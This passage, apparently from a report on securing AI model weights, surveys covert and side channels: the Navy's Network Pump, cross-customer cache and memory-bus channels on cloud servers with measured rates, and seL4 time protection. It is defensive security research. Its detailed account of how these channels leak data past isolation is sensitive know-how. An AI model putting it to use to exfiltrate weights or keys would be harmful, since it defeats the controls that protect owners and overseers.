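The random delay follows an exponential distribution, in which short delays are more common than long ones but there is no maximum. If there were a maximum, High could signal Low by waiting longer than that before responding, because the extra delay could only have come from High. A real device has to stop waiting eventually, but its designers can set the time limit far above the average delay.

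The Pump can also recover from a crash. It can keep its buffer in memory that survives a loss of power, and it numbers messages so it can recognize any that Low sends twice.

### The capacity bound

A Trojan horse at High can control Low's waiting time directly only by responding slowly enough to fill the buffer. But slow responses raise the moving average, which slows the acknowledgements to Low and makes the buffer harder to fill. Kang and Moskowitz examined three ways around this. High could respond quickly for a while to bring the average down, then pause to fill the buffer and send one signal. It could keep sending signals after the pause, while the average was still high. Or it could ignore the buffer and signal by changing the average.

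They concluded that each signal would take at least *m* times as long as the shortest reply. If the moving average covers at least as many messages as the buffer can hold, *n*, the capacity is at most

C = 1/(n·O).

With a 10-millisecond overhead, a 100-message buffer reduces the limit from 100 bits per second to 1, and a 1,000-message buffer reduces it to 0.1. On a faster link with a 0.1-millisecond overhead, the 100-message buffer would allow 100 bits per second, so a faster link needs a larger buffer for the same protection.

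Without the Pump, a designer could reduce the leak to 1 bit per second by limiting how often High sends acknowledgements. But Low has to wait for each acknowledgement, so it could then send only roughly one message a second. The Pump allows many more messages for the same estimated leak.

The formula rests partly on judgment and is not a proven limit. Kang and Moskowitz found a full analysis of signaling through the average too complicated and wrote only that "we feel" the limit holds there. They also seem to count one bit per signal, although High could send more than one by choosing among several clearly different delays. The true capacity may therefore be somewhat higher than the formula gives.

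A channel with low capacity can also leak a short secret, because capacity measures the long-run rate. Moskowitz and Kang give the example of a channel whose first bit takes one unit of time, the second two, the third four and so on. Its capacity is zero, yet it sends four bits without error in 15 units of time. They propose a "small message criterion", which also considers how long the secret is and how accurately it has to arrive. For a secret as large as model weights, the long-run rate is the more useful measure.

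### The Quantized Pump

Other researchers looked for a design whose limit was easier to prove. *Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One-Way Communication Systems* (Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues, 1997) described the original Pump as very hard to analyze. In their Quantized Pump, one trusted process deals with Low and another with High. The High process sends the Low process a single bit every *T* seconds, instructing it to raise or lower the rate at which it accepts data. Nothing else passes downward, so the covert channel can carry at most 1/*T* bits per second.

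If High slows down, the Low process may take many seconds to reduce its rate enough, and the buffer must hold the data that arrives in the meantime. Ogurtsov and colleagues compared three rules for changing the rate. The buffer sizes below follow from their formulas for a link that carries up to 1 megabyte per second, adjusts its rate in steps of 10 kilobytes per second and sends back one bit per second. The last column compares each version with a simple buffer without covert channel protection.

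| Version | Raising the rate | Lowering the rate | Largest buffer needed | Data throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | By one step | By one step | About 50 megabytes | 100% |
| Logarithmic | By one step | By twice the previous reduction | About 6 megabytes | 90% |
| Linear | By one step | To zero | 1 megabyte | 45% |

Sending back one bit every ten seconds would require a buffer ten times as large, or about 500 megabytes for the original version. That was a lot of memory in 1997 but is very little for a data center today. The Quantized Pump therefore shows that a reliable upward link can have a very low, predictable limit on its return signal without losing speed.

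### Later bounds and deployment

*Directed information and the NRL network pump* (Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, 2010) derived an upper bound on the original Pump's capacity by treating the Pump as a communication system with feedback. The timing of an acknowledgement affects when Low sends its next message, which affects what High can do. Directed information measures how much one sequence of events influences another as they unfold, without counting influence in the opposite direction. The group, which included Kang and Moskowitz, published a fuller analysis as Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues (2012). Both papers cover only certain situations, so 19 years after the first design there was still no general proof of how much a Pump could leak.

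The Navy used the Pump anyway. The first design connected one sender to one receiver. *A network pump* (Kang, Moskowitz and Lee, 1996) extended it to networks, where many senders and receivers must share the device fairly and none should be able to block the others. Software called wrappers translates between each application and the Pump. The wrappers do not need to be trustworthy, because the Pump alone enforces the restriction on what returns to Low.

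The laboratory finished a hardware version in January 2004. *The Pump*, a retrospective by Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, reported that about 60 units were in use at Department of Defense facilities and that the price for department customers was $3,000. The Navy had accredited the device as a critical part of systems that connect networks of different classifications. Each unit had two microprocessors, one for the High network and one for the Low, which exchanged data through shared memory.

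Sixty units is a small number, but unlike Digital's VAX kernel, the Pump became a finished product that people used. The designers attributed this to perseverance, patient customers and funding to turn a research project into a certified product.

The Naval Research Laboratory's *History and Heritage* now lists the Network Pump among the laboratory's notable accomplishments and describes it as working "without leakage of information" from High to Low. The designers claimed less, since their papers describe a leak that the Pump slows but does not stop.

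### Data that has to leave

The Pump suits applications that send a lot of data to High and need very little in return, such as copying a Low database to a High one. A model service that keeps its weights at High must instead send its answers out to Low. A diode that only lets data into High would block those answers, and reversing it would let the weights out too.

In military security terms, every answer is a downgrade, a transfer of High information to people at Low. Digital's designers had worried about data hidden in downgraded files, and Proctor and Neumann considered such leaks unavoidable. They wanted a person to carry out some critical step by hand. A public service cannot have a person check every answer. A Pump could make the timing of answers less informative, but it would not affect the information in their text. Its methods are more useful for links that mainly bring data into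 a weight enclave. Outgoing answers would need a cap on their total volume.

### Radio, sound and heat

Malicious software can send data from a computer to a receiver it has no link with, if the receiver is close enough to detect the computer's physical emissions. Hanspach and Goetz (2013), in *On Covert Acoustical Mesh Networks in Air*, sent data between laptops using sound at the edge of human hearing. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University used a display's radio emissions in *AirHopper* (2014), heat in *BitWhisper* (2015) and cooling-fan noise in *Fansmitter* (2016). The leak times below assume the highest reported rate.

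| Signal | Greatest distance | Highest rate | 64-bit key | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from a display | 7 meters | 480 bits/s | Under 1 second | 530 years |
| Sound from a speaker | 19.7 meters | 20 bits/s | 3 seconds | 13,000 years |
| Noise from a fan | 8 meters | 900 bits/hour | 4 minutes | 1 million years |
| Heat | 40 centimeters | 8 bits/hour | 8 hours | 114 million years |

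These channels threaten keys and passwords much more than whole sets of model weights. A thief who gets an encryption key this way may still be able to decrypt a stolen copy of the weights.

Governments have long had rules, known as TEMPEST, against such emissions, mainly radio and electrical signals. The NATO standard SDIP-27 has three levels of protection, for places where an eavesdropper might get within about 1 meter, 20 meters or 100 meters of the equipment. Operators can use shielded equipment, put ordinary equipment in a shielded room or keep outsiders at a distance. They must also keep wiring that carries unencrypted secrets apart from other wiring, which might pick up the signal and carry it out of the building. Radio shielding does not necessarily stop sound, and a computer without speakers still has noisy fans, so operators of sensitive rooms also need to keep out phones and other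 devices with microphones.

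## Cloud servers shared between customers

While military installations moved toward separate computers, commercial customers increasingly shared them. By 2009, anyone with a credit card could rent a virtual machine on Amazon's Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2) for about ten cents an hour. Like other cloud providers, Amazon kept its costs down by running several customers' virtual machines on each physical server.

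Digital had designed its VAX kernel for much the same arrangement, but cloud providers left out most of its precautions. EC2's hypervisor kept customers out of each other's memory, though their programs still shared processors, memory buses and disks. EC2 also let customers read the processor's cycle counter, which advances more than two billion times a second, whereas Digital had kept accurate clocks away from its virtual machines.

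Sharing servers between customers let providers use capacity that a single customer would have left idle. It also created covert channels, but using them broke no rule. Xu, Bailey and colleagues (2011) noted in *An Exploration of L2 Cache Covert Channels in Virtualized Environments* that public clouds do not restrict the flow of information between customers. Two programs can already exchange data over the network.

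Covert channels matter when a customer tries to isolate a virtual machine. Suppose a company processes secret data in a virtual machine with no network access. A Trojan horse in that machine could signal through the shared hardware to a virtual machine that a thief has rented on the same server. The thief first has to get onto that server. *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues, 2009) reported that, in some realistic scenarios, spending a few dollars on EC2 gave an attacker a 40% chance of placing a virtual machine on the same server as a chosen target.

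### First measurements on EC2

Ristenpart and colleagues then measured three covert channels between virtual machines on EC2. The channel that used competition for the hard disk carried 0.0005 bits per second, about one bit every 33 minutes, and the one that used competition for the memory bus carried 0.006 bits per second. The fastest, at about 0.2 bits per second, used the processor's level 2 (L2) cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. If the sender pushes the receiver's data out of the cache, the receiver's next reads take longer.

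The researchers gave no error rates and had not tried to make the disk and bus channels fast. They were mainly interested in side channels and treated the covert channels as evidence that side channels might exist too. For example, they could estimate how much traffic a neighboring website received. On a similar machine in the laboratory, they could time someone's keystrokes in another virtual machine, missing only 5%.

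Xu and colleagues measured how fast the L2 channel could carry data. In their laboratory, it carried 215.11 bits per second with 5.12% of the bits wrong. On EC2, it averaged 3.20 bits per second with 9.28% wrong, and its best run reached 10.46 bits per second. The EC2 average amounts to about 1.8 reliable bits per second by the capacity formula for a noisy channel.

Much of the difference came from how EC2 assigned processors. It limited each small virtual machine to 40% of a processor's time and often moved virtual machines between cores, the separate processing units on a chip. About half the time, a virtual machine stayed on the same core for 10 milliseconds or less. The two programs could signal only when they were on cores that shared the cache, and only 10.5% of the transmission time produced a usable reading. Xu and colleagues concluded that the channel threatened only small secrets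 such as passwords and keys.

### A channel through the memory bus

Wu, Xu and Wang, in *Whispers in the Hyper-space* (2012), argued that the L2 cache was the wrong component for a covert channel. A program in a virtual machine cannot tell exactly which part of the cache its data occupies. The sender and receiver also have to take turns in the right order, and some pairs of cores share no cache.

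Other customers' work also interfered with the channel, and Xu and colleagues probably underestimated how much. When they ran a busy web application beside the channel in the laboratory, the channel slowed by less than 6%, and they judged the effect very limited. But Wu and colleagues pointed out that the error rate had risen from about 1% to between 20% and 30%. If a quarter of the bits are wrong, a channel running at 81 bits per second can reliably carry only about 15 bits per second.

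Wu and colleagues instead used the memory bus, which the VAX channel of 1991 had also used. Certain processor operations delay memory access for the whole machine, and a program on any core can detect the delay, so the sender and receiver did not need to share a cache or take turns. In the laboratory, this channel carried 746.8 bits per second with an error rate of 0.09%. The laboratory server had a newer design without a shared memory bus, but the same operations still slowed the whole machine.

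On EC2, the channel at first carried 343.5 bits per second with 0.39% errors. After 12 to 15 transmissions it became slightly slower and less accurate, and after another five to eight it had too many errors to be usable. This apparently happened because the hypervisor had begun to ration the two virtual machines' processor time. Wu and colleagues slowed the signal and added more error correction, which brought the channel to 107.9 bits per second with 0.75% errors. That is just above the Orange Book's threshold for a high rate and enough to leak more than a megabyte a day.

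### Error-free transmission through the last-level cache

Each processor also has a larger last-level cache, which all its cores share. In *Hello from the Other Side* (2017), Maurice, Weber and colleagues used this cache to send 9 megabytes of image data between two virtual machines on EC2 at 45.25 kilobytes per second (about 362,000 bits per second), without errors. The connection was reliable enough to carry an SSH session (the standard encrypted way to log in to a remote computer), which a few errors would have broken.

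Maurice and colleagues showed that a cache channel can work despite noise, but that standard error-correcting codes alone are not enough. Earlier researchers had assumed either that such codes would be enough or that noise would defeat the channel. If the hypervisor pauses the receiver, it misses some bits, and if the hypervisor pauses the sender, the receiver records bits that nobody sent. Every later bit is then out of place, which ordinary codes cannot repair. Maurice and colleagues first made the two programs detect these gaps and resend what was lost, then used a standard code with about 10% redundancy to correct the remaining errors.

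They also tested whether a busy machine protects its users. With web servers and artificial workloads running on the sender, the receiver and a third virtual machine, the channel still carried 37.42 kilobytes per second without errors. The heaviest load tested kept the two programs from connecting, but it only slowed an existing connection to 34.27 kilobytes per second.

### Laboratory results from 2025 and 2026

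The fastest recent results come from laboratories, and not all of them would apply between unrelated cloud customers. *Multi-Line Prefetch Covert Channel with Huge Pages* (2025) reports a peak of 4,940 kilobytes per second between programs that shared some memory. Maurice and colleagues noted that most clouds, including EC2, do not let customers share memory this way.

Neela, Fiedler and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Look at Quality-of-Service Feature Effects on Side Channels*, measured a last-level cache channel that needed no shared memory. On a current AMD server processor, it carried 60.54 kilobytes per second, or about 484,000 bits per second, with 0.52% errors. This is the best recent figure to compare with the cloud measurements, but the conditions were easier. Both programs ran directly on the server, on a group of cores with no other work, and the researchers had configured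 the machine to reduce noise.

New hardware features can make channels even faster. *Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs* (2026) examined a last-level cache that compresses data to fit more in. Decompression time provided a channel of about 2.9 million bits per second with a 0.98% error rate, 13 times the rate of the usual method in the same tests. Accelerators also have covert channels. *NVBleed* (2025) measured one of about 71,000 bits per second between linked graphics processors on a Google Cloud machine.

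The last column below shows how long a terabyte would take at each rate, ignoring errors.

| Measurement | Setting | Shared component | Bits per second | Error rate | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ristenpart and colleagues | EC2 | Hard disk | 0.0005 | Not given | 500 million years |
| Ristenpart and colleagues | EC2 | Memory bus | 0.006 | Not given | 42 million years |
| Ristenpart and colleagues | EC2 | L2 cache | 0.2 | Not given | 1.3 million years |
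| Xu and colleagues | Laboratory | L2 cache | 215 | 5.12% | 1,200 years |
| Xu and colleagues | EC2 | L2 cache | 3.2 | 9.28% | 79,000 years |
| Wu and colleagues | Laboratory | Memory system | 747 | 0.09% | 340 years |
| Wu and colleagues | EC2, at first | Memory bus | 344 | 0.39% | 740 years |
| Wu and colleagues | EC2, with rationed processor time | Memory bus | 108 | 0.75% | 2,300 years |
| Maurice and colleagues | EC2 | Last-level cache | 362,000 | 0% | 8 months |
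| Neela and colleagues | Laboratory, no virtual machines | Last-level cache | 484,000 | 0.52% | 6 months |

In eight years, the fastest covert channel on EC2 went from 0.2 bits per second, well below the Orange Book's mark of 100, to more than 360,000. The more important limit for AI models is the rate that would leak all the weights while they are still valuable. For a terabyte of weights that stays valuable for two years, that rate is about 127,000 bits per second, and the 2017 channel is almost three times as fast.

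A thief would need to keep such a channel running next to the same server for eight months. But a popular model runs on many servers, each with its own copy of the weights. If the thief had a receiver beside each of 100 servers, and each server sent a different part of the weights, the leak would take less than three days.

### Reasons for the increase

Part of the increase came from using faster components. A cache read takes nanoseconds, while a disk read takes milliseconds. The later channels also worked across cores, so the sender and receiver could run at the same time instead of waiting for the hypervisor to switch between them.

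Better synchronization and coding mattered at least as much, because the hardware was already fast enough. In 2005, four years before researchers measured 0.2 bits per second on EC2, Colin Percival estimated that a channel through a cache inside a single core could carry 400 kilobytes per second on a machine without virtual machines. The early cloud figures mostly reflected how well researchers could cope with an unpredictable hypervisor.

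Gray had warned that such tests show only a minimum rate. Wu and colleagues found that people had nevertheless concluded from the early rates that covert channels could do little harm in the cloud. A security limit based on the 2009 or 2011 measurements would have been wrong by a factor of at least 30,000 by 2017.

### Dedicated servers

Ristenpart and colleagues thought the only foolproof solution was to let customers pay for servers that nobody else could use. They calculated that the extra cost per customer need not exceed the cost of one physical machine, since only the customer's last machine would be partly empty. For a large customer, this would be a small part of the total bill.

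Amazon soon offered such a service, at a price that discouraged small customers. According to Wu and colleagues, in January 2012 a dedicated virtual machine cost 23.5% more per hour than an ordinary one, and each customer paid a flat fee of $10 an hour per region. For a customer with 20 small virtual machines, this made the dedicated service 6.12 times more expensive. The flat fee would have mattered much less to a customer with thousands of machines, such as a company serving a large AI model.

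Wu and colleagues suggested a cheaper compromise in which at most two customers share a server and each has a fixed neighbor. A thief could no longer choose a target, but the channel between the two neighbors would remain.

A dedicated server does not prevent covert channels between the customer's own programs. If a company runs its model and some less trusted software on the same machine, a Trojan horse in one can signal to the other. Programs that do not share a processor core can also communicate through shared storage. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes a timing channel through the page cache, the copies of recently read files that an operating system keeps in memory. The channel worked between virtual machines and between containers, which are a lighter form of isolation. With gVisor, software that adds another layer between a container and the operating system,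 the timing varied more, but the error rate stayed below 2%.

### Separate cores and divided caches

Providers can also let customers share a server without sharing a core at the same time. Hyper-threading, a feature of many processors, lets two programs run on one core at once, sharing its smallest and fastest caches. By 2012, cloud operators commonly turned hyper-threading off for security, according to Wu and colleagues. Turning it off loses the work a second program could do while the first is waiting. It closes the kind of channel that Percival described but not the later ones, which ran between cores.

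The hypervisor can close some covert channels between customers by dividing up the last-level cache. Many server processors let it reserve parts of the cache for particular groups of programs, so that one customer's work does not slow down another's. If two customers have separate parts, neither can push out the other's data. This blocks channels like the one on EC2 in 2017, but not channels that rely on shared memory. Neela and colleagues cite an earlier warning that Intel never intended its version of this feature as a security mechanism.

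Dividing the cache slows programs down and can separate only a limited number of customers. The AMD processor that Neela and colleagues tested has a cache of 16 parts and supports at most 16 groups, so on a server with more than 16 customers, some have to share a group. When they restricted a virtual machine to one part, a web browser in it ran at half its normal speed. If the sender and receiver are in the same group, the division helps them, because a smaller cache is quicker to fill. The channel ran at 60.54 kilobytes per second when both programs shared 5 parts, compared with 26.57 when they shared 15.

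The same processors can limit how much data a group of programs moves to and from memory. Neela and colleagues found that this limit creates a new covert channel, although it might seem a natural defense against memory-bus channels. Programs in the same group share an allowance, so one can tell when another is using it. The channel carried up to 205.8 bytes (about 1,650 bits) per second and did not exist when the limit was off. Lee Schiller's disk quota channel in the 1970s also arose from a mechanism for sharing a resource fairly.

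Another option is to make clocks inaccurate, as Digital did, but some channels do not need a clock. *Memory DisOrder* (2026) describes one that relies on the order in which a processor performs reads and writes. It worked between virtual machines, but only at about a hundredth of the 16 bits per second it reached on a graphics processor.

Wu and colleagues expected more from detection by the provider. Processors already count events such as cache misses and holds on the memory bus, so a hypervisor can look for unusual patterns with little overhead. It can then move a suspicious virtual machine to a server of its own. A false alarm does an innocent customer little harm, which avoids a weakness of the Orange Book's audits. Someone still has to know which events to count, and Wu and colleagues noted that a detector built for cache channels would miss theirs.

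### Attacks outside the laboratory

None of these studies reports a real thief using a covert channel between cloud customers. A Trojan horse on an ordinary cloud server rarely needs one. Xu and colleagues mention easier routes, such as hiding data in network traffic or in a public server's responses. A weight enclave is supposed to close or limit those routes, so thieves' use of them on ordinary servers is weak evidence of what an attacker would do in an enclave.

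Side channels, which need no Trojan horse in the victim's machine, have more evidence behind them. The most serious ones exploit transient execution, in which a processor works ahead on instructions it may not need and leaves traces of secret data. Security Boulevard's *A New Security Threat to Public Clouds From Old Vulnerabilities* (2025) reported that nobody had announced a realistic attack of this type, but described a new attack, L1TF Reloaded, that researchers had run on dedicated servers at Amazon and Google. *Rain* (2026) reported that the attack took an average of 15 hours to obtain the secret key of a web server in another virtual machine.

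Amazon said that the attack did not affect customers' data on its current Nitro system, while Google applied new fixes, according to CyberScoop. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* describes another attack, developed at ETH Zurich, that broke the isolation between a virtual machine and its host and exposed cryptographic keys.

In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Side-Channel Attack* reported an experiment on Cloudflare Workers, a service in daily use that runs many customers' small programs side by side. One program obtained a login token from another at up to 12 bits per second, 360 times the rate of a 2021 attack. Both programs were part of the experiment. A criminal would have little reason to disclose such an attack, and the victim might never find out, because logs would not normally record the theft.

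## The seL4 kernel and the attempt to close timing channels

The defenses on cloud servers mostly dealt with one shared component at a time. Researchers in Sydney have tried to make seL4, a small operating system kernel, close every timing channel between programs that take turns on a processor, and to prove mathematically that it does.

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine. seL4 provides only the basics, such as memory, access rights and messages between programs, and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. In 2009, its developers finished a proof that its C code does only what its specification allows. The proof took about 25 person-years, and a computer checked every step. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) called seL4 the only general-purpose kernel with such a complete proof.

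### Noninterference

Matching a specification does not by itself keep secrets. For that, the developers had to prove noninterference, which means that what High does makes no difference to what Low can observe. Suppose a machine runs twice from the same starting state, except that High holds a different secret:

- Run 1: the secret is 0, and Low reads the values 5, 5, 8.
- Run 2: the secret is 1, and Low reads the values 5, 5, 8.

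Low cannot tell the runs apart, so it learns nothing about the secret. If the last value in run 2 were 9, Low could determine which secret High held. Noninterference requires the runs to look the same to Low for every possible secret and every program High might run.

In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for the seL4 kernel's 8,830 lines of C. Their version also covers policies that let information flow one way between two domains (groups of programs that the kernel keeps apart). They assumed that every program outside the kernel was malicious, knew all the code and was working with the others.

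Murray and colleagues could not just add this to the earlier proof, because a program can match its specification and still leak. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a random number function whose specification lets it return any integer. A version that returns a secret integer satisfies that specification. Murray and colleagues therefore had to remove every choice the specification left open whose result a user could see, which took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

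The work uncovered storage channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last access right to it disappears, so a program that gave up its own right could find out whether another domain still held one. The fix was to keep a spare copy of every such right where no program could reach it.

Any storage channel in the state that the seL4 proof models would make the proof fail, so the proof does not need the complete list of channels that Lampson doubted anyone could make. But the model has to be accurate. If a processor had registers that the model left out and the kernel never cleared, programs could signal through them and the proof would still hold. Murray and colleagues also assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 450 lines of assembly code were correct, and that devices could not access memory directly.

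The proof leaves out timing because the specification contains no detailed model of time. If Low's third value arrived a millisecond later in run 2, the values would still match, but a Low program with a clock could read the secret. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, concluded that it had to study timing channels by experiment.

### Two defenses on six processors

Cock, Ge and colleagues spent about 2,000 hours measuring timing channels on seL4 for *The Last Mile* (2014). In their main test, a sender and a receiver took turns on one processor core. The sender filled part of the cache with its own data, and the receiver counted how many blocks of its own memory it could read and change in a millisecond. The count fell as the sender displaced more of the receiver's data from the cache. On the Samsung Exynos4412, each count revealed about 7 bits, and the receiver could make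 333 counts a second.

Researchers tried two defenses in seL4. Instruction-based scheduling ends a program's turn after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time, so the length of a turn no longer works as a clock. It required changing only 18 lines of code on Arm processors, but it helps only if the receiving program has no other clock, such as a network connection. Cache coloring gives the sending and receiving programs separate parts of the cache and lets the receiver keep its clocks.

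| Processor | Released | No defense | Instruction-based scheduling | Cache coloring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freescale iMX.31 | 2005 | 1,400 bits/s | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| Intel E6550 | 2007 | 1,500 | 9.5 | 76 |
| TI DM3730 | 2010 | 1,800 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| TI AM3358 | 2011 | 1,600 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| Freescale iMX.6 | 2011 | 2,100 | Not tested | 12 |
| Samsung Exynos4412 | 2012 | 2,400 | 400 | 27 |

Both defenses worked best on simple processors. Instruction-based scheduling failed on the more complex Exynos4412. The receiver used ten instructions per block, so it should have reached exactly 10,000 blocks in a turn of 100,000 instructions. But the processor ended each turn slightly late, and the delay depended on how often the receiver had to wait for memory, which the sender could influence.

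Coloring left a measurable channel on all six processors. On the Exynos4412, part of it came from the translation buffer, which stores the locations of recently used memory pages. Clearing that buffer at every switch reduced the leak only from 27 to 25 bits per second, and Cock and colleagues could not find the source of the rest. At 25 bits per second, a 1,024-bit key leaks in about 40 seconds and a terabyte of model weights in about 10,000 years.

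The search also revealed a new channel on one Arm processor, where the counter that programs use to measure time skipped a cycle whenever the processor wrongly predicted a program's next step. A sender could cause these errors deliberately to leak 1,100 bits per second, unless the kernel gave each program its own version of the counter.

Cock and colleagues had ruled out adding noise, the method used in Digital's fuzzy time, because cutting a channel's capacity by more than a factor of ten takes an enormous amount of noise. They also had evidence from a real network, where they used a rented machine in Oregon to time the replies of a server in Sydney and work out which of two encrypted messages it had received. A single reply let them guess correctly about 62% of the time, despite irregular delays over 12,000 kilometers of network.

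### How time protection works

Qian Ge and colleagues combined coloring with several other measures in *Time Protection*. Unlike fuzzy time, time protection leaves the clocks accurate and tries to remove the delays that one domain can cause another. It works as follows:

1. **Color the memory.** Each domain gets memory that uses its own part of the shared caches.
2. **Copy the kernel.** Each domain gets its own copy of the kernel's code and nearly all its data, in memory of that domain's colors.
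3. **Flush the core.** When the processor switches domains, the kernel clears the small caches inside the core, the translation buffer and the branch predictors, which guess what a program will do next.
4. **Load the shared data.** The kernel reads the few items that its copies still share, so that they are in the cache whatever the last domain did.
5. **Pad the switch.** The kernel waits until a fixed time has passed since the timer ended the last domain's turn, then starts the next domain.

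The kernel also blocks each domain's device interrupts during other domains' turns. Otherwise, a sender could set a timer to interrupt the receiver.

Coloring works because a memory page's address determines which part of a large cache can hold it. Pages of different colors never compete for the same space. If the cache has size *S*, each block can go in any of *w* places, and a page has size *P*, the number of colors is

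S / (w · P).

A one-megabyte cache with *w* = 16 and four-kilobyte pages therefore has 16 colors, which the kernel can divide among the domains. The smallest caches usually have only one color, so the kernel has to flush them instead.

Two of the other steps, separate kernels and padding, address channels that coloring leaves open. Without separate kernels, a sender can signal by choosing which system call to make, because each call leaves different kernel code in the cache. On an Intel processor, this channel carried 395 bits per second even though the programs' own memory was colored. Padding is necessary because flushing a cache includes writing changed data back to memory, so the flush time depends on what the last domain did.

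### Leakage and cost

The tests used an Intel Core i7 and an Arm Cortex-A9. The table gives the average information per observation in thousandths of a bit. The figure in parentheses is the highest reading that measurement error alone would plausibly produce, so a result at or below it is not evidence of a leak.

| Source of the signal | Intel, before | Intel, after | Arm, before | Arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
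| Level 1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| Level 1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| Translation buffer | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch target buffer | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history buffer | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
| Level 2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |
| Length of the flush | 8.4 | 0.5 (0.5) | 1,400 | 16.3 (24.6) |

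Most of the channels shrank by a factor of a hundred or more, and the kernel channel fell from 790 to 0.6. The clear exception was Intel's level 2 cache, where a real leak remained. At one observation every two milliseconds, as in the kernel test, it would leak about 25 bits per second.

Some of the Arm results are weaker than they look. The branch target buffer originally leaked 7.5 thousandths of a bit, but the later test could not distinguish a leak below 73.5 thousandths from chance, so it is not evidence that time protection closed that channel.

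Performance fell only slightly. With half of the cache, most benchmark programs ran less than 2% slower on Intel and less than 1% slower on Arm. The largest slowdown on Arm was 6.5%, which fell to 2.5% when the program got three-quarters of the cache. Padding added at most 0.7%. Some programs ran faster when they shared the processor with an attacker, because the attacker could no longer displace their data.

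These overheads are small because switches are rare. A protected switch took about 30 microseconds, compared with less than one on the unprotected Intel system, but each turn lasted 10 milliseconds. The information-flow proof requires a fixed schedule, which wastes time when a domain has nothing to do, and the benchmarks do not include that time.

### State that the kernel cannot reset

The remaining Intel leak came mainly from a part of the processor that the kernel could not clear. The designers of time protection suspected the prefetcher, which loads the data a program is likely to need next, based on its earlier memory accesses. When they turned the prefetcher off, the leak fell from 50.5 to 6.4, still slightly above the 4.1 that could arise by chance.

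Ge, Yarom and colleagues had already pointed out in *Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016) that anything in a processor that depends on past programs and affects the speed of later ones is a potential timing channel. A kernel can reset such state only if the manufacturer provides a way. Intel's processor could empty all its caches together but had no usable instruction for emptying the level 1 caches alone. The kernel had to fill them with its own data to displace everything else, and whether this worked depended on replacement rules that Intel does not publish.

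Kernel developers cannot fix this in software. The time protection team therefore asked manufacturers to extend the contract between hardware and software, the published description of what a processor's instructions do. Manufacturers would not have to reveal how a predictor or prefetcher works, but they would have to provide a way to reset it.

### A reset instruction for RISC-V

The researchers could change the hardware without waiting for Intel or Arm, because RISC-V is an open instruction set and some of its processor designs are also open. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) proposed an instruction called fence.t, or temporal fence, to keep what ran before it from affecting the timing of what runs after it.

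In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022), Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues compared three versions on CVA6, a fairly simple open processor. The first cleared the well-known caches and predictors. After testing it, they found smaller components that could also affect timing, such as the random number generator that chooses which cache entry to replace, and the second version cleared those too.

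The third version clears everything in the core except what programs need to continue correctly, such as their registers. Designers therefore have to list only what the processor must keep, rather than everything that might leak. If they forget something, a program will probably fail, which they are much more likely to notice than a leak.

The full reset was the most effective of the three. It took about 21,000 processor cycles per switch with one type of cache and 3,000 with another. At a billion cycles and a thousand switches a second, that is 2.1% or 0.3% of the processor's time. The extra circuits increased the chip's area by 0.13%.

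High-performance processors are harder to reset because they mix state that programs need with state that only affects speed. For example, they keep moving a program's registers between physical locations and track each one in a hidden table. The table can affect timing, but clearing it would lose the program's data. Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) solved this in *fence.t.s* by having the kernel copy the registers to memory, reset the core and then load them back.

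Wistoff and colleagues tested the method on the OpenC910, a commercial design that already had all but one of the necessary instructions. Benchmarks ran 1.0% slower on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the 2.1% for CVA6, because they assumed a tenth as many switches. They reported that the method closes all timing channels inside the core, but their published measurements cover only the two level 1 caches and a branch predictor. For the other components, the claim depends on the reset clearing everything. They chose the length of the padding by experiment and did not prove that it covers the slowest possible switch.

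### From measurement to proof

A test can miss a channel that is too small to measure or that nobody thought to look for. A proof would have to cover every possible sequence of memory accesses, but modern processors reorder instructions, so nobody outside the manufacturer knows the exact sequence.

Buckley and colleagues avoided this problem by recording every address that the kernel might touch during each operation, which overestimates what it does touch. If all of those addresses lie in the current domain's part of memory, the order of access does not matter, because the operation can affect only that domain's share of the cache. When switching domains, the kernel then flushes whatever the domains share and hides how long the flush took. This turns a question about time into one about storage, which the existing seL4 proofs can handle more easily.

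Their machine-checked proof shows that a kernel leaks nothing through the processor's hidden state if it stays within these addresses and switches domains correctly, and if the hardware separates and resets that state as specified. They had not yet proved that seL4 meets the conditions.

The attempt has already exposed a flaw in step 4 of time protection that earlier measurements had not revealed. Reading the shared data does not guarantee that it ends up in the cache in a known state, because that depends on the manufacturer's unpublished replacement rules. Buckley and colleagues found they could reduce the shared data to a little scheduling information, which the kernel always reads in the same order. When they tested separate kernels again on RISC-V, the kernel channel fell from 9.6 to 0.1 thousandths of a bit, the same as the measurement error.

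The proof was still incomplete in June 2026, when Rob Sison of the University of New South Wales described its progress in a talk. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) reports that tracking the addresses had broken the existing proofs in at least 685 places, not counting those the team had already repaired. The team then switched to a method that fixes the permitted addresses in advance. It was still applying this method to the kernel's abstract specification, and the next step was to extend the result to the C code.

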